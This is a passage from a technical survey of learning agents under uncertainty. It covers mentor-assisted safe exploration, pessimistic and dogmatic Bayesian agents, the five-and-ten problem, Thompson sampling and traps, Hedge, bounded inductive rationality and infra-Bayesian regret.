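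The agent can do much better if it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. A class with finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and trains it by occasionally asking the mentor at random. Before taking an action, the agent also compares the current input with earlier ones where it asked because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If the current input is too far from all of them, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

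With n-dimensional inputs, the agent's probability of catastrophe over all T rounds then exceeds the mentor's by at most order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The number of requests to the mentor grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, T^(−1/3) is 0.01 and T^(5/6) is 100,000.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the safety guarantee holds for every admissible definition at once. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that describe how the agent's actions affect the states it reaches, and use them to bound how much reward the agent loses relative to the mentor. The table compares this result with Kosoy's, leaving out constants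 and logarithms.

| Result | Regret | Requests for help | After a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, finitely many hypotheses | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | 32,000 and 32 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), one dimension | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 and 32,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), ten dimensions | T^(21/22) | T^(21/22) | 530,000 and 530,000 |

In ten dimensions, the agent may ask the mentor for help on more than half of its first million steps, and a realistic description of a patient or a street has far more than ten dimensions. Requests become rarer over time but never stop, so this approach doesn't solve the problem of an agent with nobody left to ask, which Demski raised in the 2019 discussion. The approach also depends on how safely the mentor can perform the task. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no one can perform a task almost always safely, it may be better not to give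 it to a machine.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that avoids new dangers without a measure of distance or a list of things to avoid. The agent is Bayesian, with a countable set of possible worlds that must include the real one. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent selects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It rates every policy by its lowest expected reward across these worlds and prefers the highest-rated one.

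The same rule applies to Demski's unfamiliar plan, which scores 30, 30 and −20 under three equally probable hypotheses, while the familiar plan scores 8 under each. With a β of 0.95, all three hypotheses count, so the agent rates the unfamiliar plan at −20 and chooses the familiar one. With a β of 0.6, two hypotheses are enough, so the agent might leave out the third and choose the unfamiliar plan.

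Such an agent would learn little by itself, because an untried action usually looks very bad in at least one of the worlds. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor. At each step, the agent picks one world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case rating by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best rating is 0, the lowest possible.

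Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent may do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that the agent's models are complex enough to detect. Imagine a doomed world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. If the agent's prior gives this world a weight of w, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

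(1 − β)/w.

Until E happens, the doomed world predicts everything exactly as well as the real one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The real world's probability is unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the doomed world therefore probably stays among the worlds the agent considers. If it does, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case rating of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a higher rating, or defers to the mentor if no policy has one.

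This guarantee is strong because nobody has to define E in advance or even recognise it when it happens. But it requires extreme caution. With a β of 0.95, the bound is below 1 only if the doomed world had a prior weight of more than 5%. If its weight was one in a million, keeping the probability of causing E at or below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because this usually raises the probability of the real world and of the doomed world with it.

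The theorem also applies to good events. The first cure for a disease is also unprecedented, and a world in which all rewards stop at the first cure is no harder to describe than one in which they stop at the first explosion. According to a corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. In the navigation example, it would not discover that the top path costs 12 unless the mentor sometimes took that path. Cohen and Hutter also admit that their agent is far too slow to run except with very simple sets of worlds, and they do not show how quickly it catches up with the mentor.

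### Cases the agent does not notice

Each of these agents needs some sign that a case is new, such as a low count, a disagreement between hypotheses or a large distance. But a traveller whose records leave out volcanic eruptions gets no such sign before the trip to the island, and an agent with the same records would neither explore nor ask. Cohen and Hutter's agent should be cautious in this case, but only because they assume that the set of worlds it considers includes the real one.

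Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study a milder case, in which the agent recognises a new state on reaching it but had never considered that the state might exist. The agent adds the state to its list and assigns it the average value of the states it already knows. Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than this average, so the average of the agent's optimistic estimates is still optimistic for the new state. The agent's regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for algorithms that know all the states from the start.

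However, Zhu and colleagues' assumptions exclude the dangerous cases. The agent returns home after every episode, and every action must have some chance of leading from any state to any other. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a δ of 0.05, this chance must be at least 0.4%. The agent will then probably have visited every state within 100 episodes. They illustrate their model with a spacecraft leaving its home planet, but a real spacecraft that flew into a star could not return, which violates this assumption.

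An agent can also stay wrong without ever meeting anything it considers new. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) contrasts two examples. In the first, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding them, some escape, and the number of cobras rises. This contradicts the governor's beliefs, so he changes them and withdraws the bounty. In the second, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise is consistent with their belief.

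Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete but can't say what is missing. For each action a, it has a probability ξ(a) that the result will be something it can't explain. It also has a single number v*, its best guess at how good its future would be after such a surprise. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a if there is no surprise).

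Suppose the tribe values a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9 and a day with neither at 0, and discounts each later day by another 10%. Performing the ritual forever is worth 90, and skipping it once is worth 81. If the tribe thinks skipping it has a 10% chance of causing a surprise and performing it has none, it will skip the ritual only if v* is above 171, almost twice the value of the best future it knows.

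A high v* makes the agent behave like an optimist and a low one like a pessimist, so the choice between these rules now depends on a single guess, the value of v*. An agent could base that guess on how its earlier surprises turned out, but it has little reason to expect the next one to turn out similarly.

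## Estimates for actions the agent does not take

The tribe with the morning ritual forecasts every sunrise correctly. Its only mistake is about what would happen if it skipped the ritual, which it never does. Any agent that chooses between actions has a milder form of this problem, because it sees the result of the action it takes but can only estimate what the others would have led to.

### Calibration and the untried action

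An agent whose actions affect what it observes can check its estimates for an action only when it takes that action. If it never takes the action, any estimate is compatible with perfect calibration. The swap-regret theorem doesn't help here, because someone who turns down a job, unlike the commuter, can't work out what the other action would have earned.

An underestimate persists because the agent avoids the action, whereas an overestimate leads the agent to take the action and discover the error. Optimistic rules such as Rmax exploit this difference by deliberately starting with estimates that are too high.

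Suppose a diner can eat at a canteen, where lunch is good half the time, or at a new café, where it is good 70% of the time. The diner knows the canteen's rate, initially considers every possible rate for the café equally likely, and cares only about today's lunch. The diner goes to the café as long as its estimated rate is at least 50%, which is true while good lunches there have been at least as common as bad ones. The probability that bad lunches will at some point outnumber good ones is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If that happens, the diner returns to the canteen permanently, forecasts a 50% chance of a good lunch every day, and is perfectly calibrated from then on.

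The path-finding agent that never tried the best route made the same kind of mistake. Realizability doesn't prevent this mistake, since the diner makes it with a prior that covers every rate, including the true one. Caring about future lunches would make the diner experiment more, but not necessarily enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this day never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first day is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt on day 100, the agent believes there is less than a 1% chance that the second action will ever give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at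 most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying. If the second action starts giving rewards on day 101, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life.

### The dogmatic prior

The agent in this example stops exploring for sensible reasons. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent with an unlucky prior may never explore at all. The theorem is about AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value of a policy, which is its average discounted reward, also lies between 0 and 1.

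Leike and Hutter construct a "hell" world for each policy that a computer could follow, such as always pulling the left lever. While the agent follows the policy, this world behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, all rewards become zero forever. The new prior, which they call dogmatic, gives this world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the original prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

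As long as the agent follows the policy, the hell world and the original prior make identical predictions. No observation can favour either, so the odds stay at 1 to ε in favour of the hell world. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of deviating is at most

ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than ε from it. With an ε of 0.01, it is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. If the left lever gives an average reward of 0.02 and the right lever gives 1, the agent will keep pulling the left lever. It will also learn to predict the left lever's reward very accurately, since AIXI's estimate for its own policy converges to the true value. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior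 makes it get only every third one right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The dogmatic prior does very little harm to prediction. It gives every sequence of observations at least ε/2 times its original probability, so by the bounded-loss property it adds at most ln(2/ε) to the total log loss. If ε is 0.01, the added loss is at most 5.3, however long the agent lives. A predictor with Solomonoff's prior can recover from almost any bad starting point because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes, but an agent's beliefs affect which data it gets.

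Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to sets of hypotheses that don't include the agent's own average prediction, by giving every world a much more probable variant that punishes deviation. The threat has no effect, however, on an agent that cares only about its next reward. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its worlds have simple states, every mistake is reversible, and it looks further and further ahead. Many real decisions don't meet these conditions, and the diner's example shows that an agent can get stuck even without a strange prior.

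### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can predict its own choice may also be unable to evaluate the actions it does not take. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected utility conditional on taking it. For the $10 note, this means dividing by the probability that the agent takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. A Bayesian agent that knows its own program is always certain of its choice, because standard probability theory requires it to know everything that follows from what it knows, including what it will do.

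An agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof that the $5 note will leave it with more money than the $10 note, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent would not take the $10 and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

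More thinking does not correct this mistake, because the agent's choice makes the absurd belief true. Uncertainty about its own actions may not correct it either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to end badly because it would be insane if it went right.

The same can happen with the notes. Suppose a robot reaches for the $5 note unless a fault diverts its arm to the $10 note, and that it drops the $10 note nine times out of ten when this happens. Its estimate of $1 for taking the $10 note is calibrated, since it gets $1 on average whenever it does so. But it would get the full $10 if it took the note deliberately.

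*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses reflective oracles, studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. To keep expected utilities defined, the agent's beliefs must contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning they give every action a positive probability after every possible history. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. If the beliefs also include the true universe, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even about its own behaviour. But they converge only along the history that actually unfolds, which does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent stops taking.

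These agents treat their own choices as evidence about the universe they live in. This allows an agent to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, since it can infer the copy's decision from its own. But it also creates a new kind of dogmatic belief. Suppose an employee is nearly certain that she lives in a universe where she goes to work every day and receives her salary. For each future day, she also gives a small probability to a universe in which the firm goes bankrupt that day and she stays at home. If these are the only universes in which she stays at home, taking tomorrow off would be conclusive evidence that the firm had gone bankrupt. She therefore never takes a day off, even though she doesn't think her absence would cause the bankruptcy. Adding a very improbable random universe would hardly change this. The 2025 work proves that, for any deterministic policy in any environment,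 there are beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response.

### Random exploration

One remedy is to force the agent to take every action occasionally. Under epsilon-exploration, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If the diner chose a restaurant by coin toss on 2% of days, about one lunch in a hundred would still be at the café. The diner would eventually learn that the café is better, though the coin toss would occasionally lead to a worse lunch. The robot could likewise learn what happens when it takes the $10 with its circuits intact.

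Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Suppose the diner tosses the coin before forming any estimates and keeps separate records for coin-toss days and ordinary days. All the good lunches at the café then go into the coin-toss record, and the estimate for choosing the café on an ordinary day never changes. An agent that knew it was not about to explore would also face the division by zero again. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of its next action should take a different one.

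A second difficulty is how often to explore. An agent that always explores at the same rate makes random mistakes forever, but if the rate falls too quickly, the agent can miss valuable opportunities. Suppose it explores on day t with probability 1/t, and a valuable opportunity arises only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. From day 1,000 onwards, the chance that it will ever explore on one of those days is less than 0.2%. Cohen and colleagues note that slowing the decline doesn't solve this in general, because the opportunity could be rarer still.

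An agent that explores randomly at a constant rate can get close to the optimum. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour and picks the best next action given that prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan ahead without knowing which strategy they will follow. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper adds constant random exploration and proves, without those assumptions, that the agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible.

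### Thompson sampling and traps

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores in a less arbitrary way. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for an agent with a countable set of possible worlds that includes the true one. Like Kosoy's delegating agent, the agent repeatedly picks a world at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that world long enough that, with discounting, later rewards matter little to it.

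The expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still available from its current position provably goes to zero. The true world's probability never goes to zero, so the agent keeps picking it. If the best policy for a false world would earn more there than the true world allows, the agent will at some point pick that world, follow the policy and find that it earns less than predicted. The false worlds that remain probable agree with the true one about the policies the agent follows, so the best policies for those worlds are nearly optimal in the true one too.

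This overcomes the dogmatic prior. With an ε of 0.01, the agent picks an ordinary world instead of the hell world about one time in a hundred. If the best policy in that world is to pull the right lever, the agent pulls it and finds that nothing terrible happens. A Bayesian maximiser with the same beliefs would never pull it, because it always acts on the average over all the worlds it considers possible.

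But the guarantee has no convergence rate, and the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rarer. Exploration can also lose far more reward than it gains. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one lever is known to give a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 unknown levers and a known one that gives 0.999, always pulling the known lever loses only 0.1 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling pulls, on average, about 50 levers that give nothing before it finds the best one.

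Leike and colleagues also prove that the agent's regret per step, measured against the policy that would have been best from the start, goes to zero if the world is recoverable. A world is recoverable, roughly, if switching to the best policy will eventually regain nearly everything, however badly the agent has acted. Without this assumption, the agent may fall into a trap and never recover.

Cohen and colleagues study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best value still available to them in every world a computer could simulate. They assume that the true world offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that any given event will then, with probability one, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation,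 because an advanced agent in the real world could still do itself serious harm unless it lost most of its abilities.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has jumped off a roof ten times and never does so again. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but where an eleventh jump brings maximum rewards forever. The agent would be missing out in that world, which contradicts the guarantee. So it has to jump an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth. If each jump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 1 in 22,000.

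The two results are compatible, because an agent that can no longer affect anything is trivially optimal. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers Thompson sampling, even when their assumption about maximum rewards fails. It shows that where disaster remains possible, an agent can't both be certain of finding the best action in every conceivable world and expect to survive. Some exploration is still safe, such as the diner's visit to the café. Giving up that certainty seems clearly right, and it makes the Bayesian agent that stops exploring look more sensible.

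Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. Their agent, Mentee, has a similar performance guarantee and is more likely to defer to the mentor the more it expects to learn. They prefer a mentor to a supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions, because a person may never think of a complicated and disastrous plan, yet might not recognise the danger if someone else proposed it.

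### When others respond to the agent's policy or forecast

Even safe and unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's program. Suppose the job pays 10 a day and stealing brings in another 50. An agent that steals only when it explores may still get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or dismisses it as an anomaly. The agent then correctly records 10 for honest days and 60 for days with a theft, but the 60 reflects only the results of random thefts. If the agent concludes that it should steal as a matter of policy, the interviewer will notice and not hire it.

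Forecasts can cause similar trouble when people act on them. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year if its depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and that they panic whenever a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 50%. A forecast of 2% is then accurate because it keeps depositors calm, and a forecast of 95% is accurate because it makes them panic. This differs from Dawid's example, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so no forecast could be accurate. Calibration gives the forecaster no reason to choose the 2% forecast over the 95% one, even though the bank is much less likely to fail if the forecast is 2%.

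A forecaster who announces 95% for 100 such banks will see about 95 of them fail and will be perfectly calibrated. The depositors also have no swap regret, because one withdrawal hardly affects the bank and each depositor was right to take the money out given what the others were doing. The forecaster cannot tell from this record that only about two of the banks would have failed after a different forecast. To find out, the forecaster would have to announce 2% for the kind of bank that has been failing 95% of the time.

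A forecaster who knows about both outcomes can choose between them. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about an agent that is told a prediction of its own action. If the agent would do whatever is predicted, the predictor controls it by choosing which prediction to announce. But the agent can decide in advance how it will respond to each prediction, and this determines which predictions can be accurate. If the depositors all agreed to leave their money in the bank whatever the forecast, 2% would be the only accurate forecast, but each depositor would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

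## Guarantees on decisions instead of beliefs

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still choose the worse restaurant every day, because calibration constrains only its forecasts. Learning theorists have therefore also looked for guarantees on choices. Some of these guarantees don't involve beliefs, while others require only that the agent earn at least as much as it estimates it will.

### Hedge

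*Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, as perhaps the best-known method of this kind. Suppose an agent has N actions, and after each round it sees what every action would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hedge then works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
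3. Multiply each action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

The number η sets how quickly the weights react. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the best choice for T rounds is √(2 ln N / T). The expected external regret is then at most

√(2T ln N).

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 215, or about 0.02 per round. With a million actions, it is still only 526.

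The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at N, from above and below. Each round multiplies it by at most exp(−η × Hedge's expected loss that round + η²/2). It is always at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(−η × that action's total loss). Together, these bounds imply that the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/2, and the recommended η makes these two terms equal. The argument for the bounded-loss property of Bayesian updating is similar. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, Hedge's weights are proportional to a Bayesian's posterior probabilities.

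Hedge would have reduced the losses of the agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin, which bought about 440 tickets over 1,000 tosses and lost about 44. Before each toss, Hedge chooses between buying and not buying, with an η of 0.037. After the run of 55 heads and 45 tails, for example, buying every ticket would have lost 5, so Hedge buys the next one with a probability of 45%. Over 1,000 tosses, it buys about 185 tickets on average and loses about 18. Whatever the sequence of tosses, its expected total is at most 37 below the better of always buying and never buying. Calibration doesn't apply to Hedge, because it has no hypotheses about the coin and makes no forecasts.

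If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes, it has to explore, and the regret bounds grow roughly with √N instead of √(ln N). A more serious limitation is that external regret treats the sequence of situations as fixed. Suppose a fisherman's lake is full the year after he fishes lightly and depleted the year after he fishes heavily.

| | Earnings if the lake is full | Earnings if the lake is depleted |
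|---|---|---|
| Fish heavily | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fish lightly | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Fishing lightly every year earns 0.8 a year. But in any given year, heavy fishing earns 0.2 more, so a fisherman using Hedge soon fishes heavily almost every year and earns about 0.3. His external regret is close to zero, because light fishing in those depleted years would have earned only 0.1. The regret bound is correct, but it leaves out the additional fish there would have been if he had fished lightly in earlier years.

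*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which reducing regret also reduces earnings. An agent chooses option a with probability p, and someone who knows p sets the payoffs. Option a pays 1/4 + p/2, and option b pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes a earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because b would have paid 1. An agent that always takes b earns 0.25 and has no regret.

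### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore assign no reward to options the agent doesn't take. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and must state an estimate of its reward when it chooses. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are rules for choosing and need not describe the world. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The list might contain every rule that a computer can evaluate within some time limit.

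The agent has to meet two requirements. It must not overestimate, which means that the average of its estimates minus its rewards,

(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t),

must be at most zero in the limit. And it must cover every hypothesis. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens only finitely often, coverage requires nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must have failed. Its record, the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

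Either requirement alone is easy to meet. An agent that always expects 0 never overestimates, and one that always expects 1 covers everything, because no promise can exceed 1. Meeting both is demanding, because coverage pushes the agent's estimates up and the agent must then obtain rewards at least that high.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a sure amount x or bet on a binary digit of π that is too distant to compute in time. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. Following it always yields x, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises some amount below 0.50, such as 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the bets it takes to test this hypothesis pay 0.50 on average,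 so it can't reject this hypothesis forever either.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5, and the agent must earn that much. To do so, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take the sure amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, this earns 0.65 on average, compared with 0.55 for always taking the sure amount and 0.50 for always betting.

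The requirements also rule out the diner who gave up on the better café after some bad lunches. Every day, a hypothesis that recommends the café promises 0.69, which is higher than this diner's estimate of 0.50, and further tests would confirm the promise. The diner must therefore return to the café often enough to find this out, though the visits need not be random. The five-and-ten problem disappears for a similar reason, because the agent receives the promised $10 whenever it tests taking the $10 note.

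### An auction among hypotheses

To show that an agent can meet both requirements, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids its promise or its whole balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and states that bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n.

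No account can go below zero, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With this formula, the limit is 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, or about 0.012 a round, and the average keeps shrinking. Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If a hypothesis keeps outpromising the agent, its balance must be lower than its promise, so it must have lost nearly all its allowance in tests.

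How soon a good hypothesis wins depends heavily on the allowance. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.7. Hypothesis 1 recommends the first option and hypothesis 10 the second, each promises exactly the reward its option gives, and ties go to the lower number. Hypothesis 10 can't win until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds with the formula above. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof and cuts this to about 660 rounds, but it gives a weaker bound on overestimation, about 0.03 a round over 10,000 rounds. The theorems guarantee good behaviour only in the limit, so by their standard an agent is equally rational with either allowance.

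The construction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Except in trivial cases, some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent used no more computing time than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.

### What such an agent achieves

If some option is sure to pay at least a certain amount in each round, and a hypothesis can identify the option and the amount quickly enough, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. If an option's payoffs are random, or look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent will earn at least their mean. So an agent choosing among lotteries whose expected values are easy to compute learns to take the one with the highest expected value. Oesterheld and colleagues thus show that their agent learns to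 maximise expected utility where this is feasible, instead of assuming that it does.

The guarantee also covers an offer that no agent with perfect foresight could evaluate. One option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it takes the second. An agent that knew both payoffs would know its own choice and would prefer the other option. Any deterministic agent has an external regret of at least 0.25 per round here. The boundedly rational agent learns to take the 0.5 because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

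When two of these agents play a game, they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by always making the same move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting, while these agents may cooperate but may also defect nearly all the time.

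The theory is deliberately short-sighted, because each promise concerns only the current round. It gives the same bad result as Hedge for the fisherman, who can see whether his lake is full. A hypothesis that recommends heavy fishing and promises 1.0 when the lake is full and 0.3 when it is not always keeps its promises, so the agent has to follow it and deplete the lake.

Oesterheld and colleagues use estimates in a theory about choices because a simpler rule, which follows whichever policy has earned more in its tests, does not work. Suppose some rounds offer 0.2 or 0.4 and others offer 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent tests "take the larger number" only in the low-paying rounds, that policy earns 0.4. If it tests "take the smaller number" only in the high-paying rounds, that policy earns 0.6 and wrongly appears better. Promises remove this bias because the agent compares each policy's earnings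 with the amount promised for that round. Random testing would also remove it, but they don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. Their agent therefore needs estimates of its own earnings that are not too high on average, which is a much weaker condition than the calibration Demski asked for in 2019.

### Regret over a class of environments

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI safety, uses a different kind of regret. An agent's regret in an environment is the difference between what it earns and what it would have earned by following the best policy for that environment from the start. The agent should have low regret in every environment in the class it might face. This measure accounts for the fisherman's effect on the lake, because it evaluates "always fish lightly" on the full lake that policy would have produced.

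A guarantee of this kind is impossible if the class contains traps that the agent can't recognise in advance, which is why Kosoy studied agents with advisors. It also doesn't apply if the true environment is outside the class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that this problem is hard to avoid when agents learn about one another, because a strategy that does well against every strategy in a class may itself fall outside the class.

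Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Such a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution. It is true if the actual distribution is always in the set. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

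*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example in which Bob, a Bayesian, bets on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, picks the question. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob thinks his chances are even whichever question Omega picks, so he expects to gain 5 cents a bet. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a bet on average.

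Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has no theory of how Omega picks the question, so she allows for every possibility. In the worst case any predictable bet loses money, so she declines. If she had a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she could do better by flipping it to choose her answer. She would then be right half the time whatever Omega did, and would gain 5 cents a bet.

### Learning which partial hypothesis is true

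Ingrid has one hypothesis and nothing to learn. With several, an infra-Bayesian agent can learn which guarantees it can rely on. Suppose a trader chooses each day between a northern and a southern market, with earnings between 0 and 1, and knows that at least one of these hypotheses is true:

| | Expected earnings in the north | Expected earnings in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | at least 0.4 | at least 0.2 |
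| Hypothesis B | at least 0.2 | at least 0.6 |

Earnings above these minimums may depend on the weather, rivals or where the trader went last week. The trader starts in the south and stays unless average earnings there fall clearly below 0.6. If they do, hypothesis B is almost certainly false, so the trader moves north and can count on at least 0.4. Either way, the trader eventually earns about as much as the true hypothesis guarantees, without a correct model of either market.

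Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret in this way for a very general class of problems, as the gap between the agent's reward and the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. They suggest using this definition for a household robot, which can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can only give bounds on what people will do. They note that the more usual comparison with the best action in hindsight can force regret to grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

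This makes realizability easier to satisfy but does not remove the need for it. The hypothesis that all earnings are between 0 and 1 is certainly true, but its worst case is 0, so it guarantees nothing. A hypothesis with a useful worst case is stronger, so it can be false. The approach helps when someone can find limits that are reliable and high enough to matter. An engineer can often do this for a bridge, but an investor usually can't for a share price.

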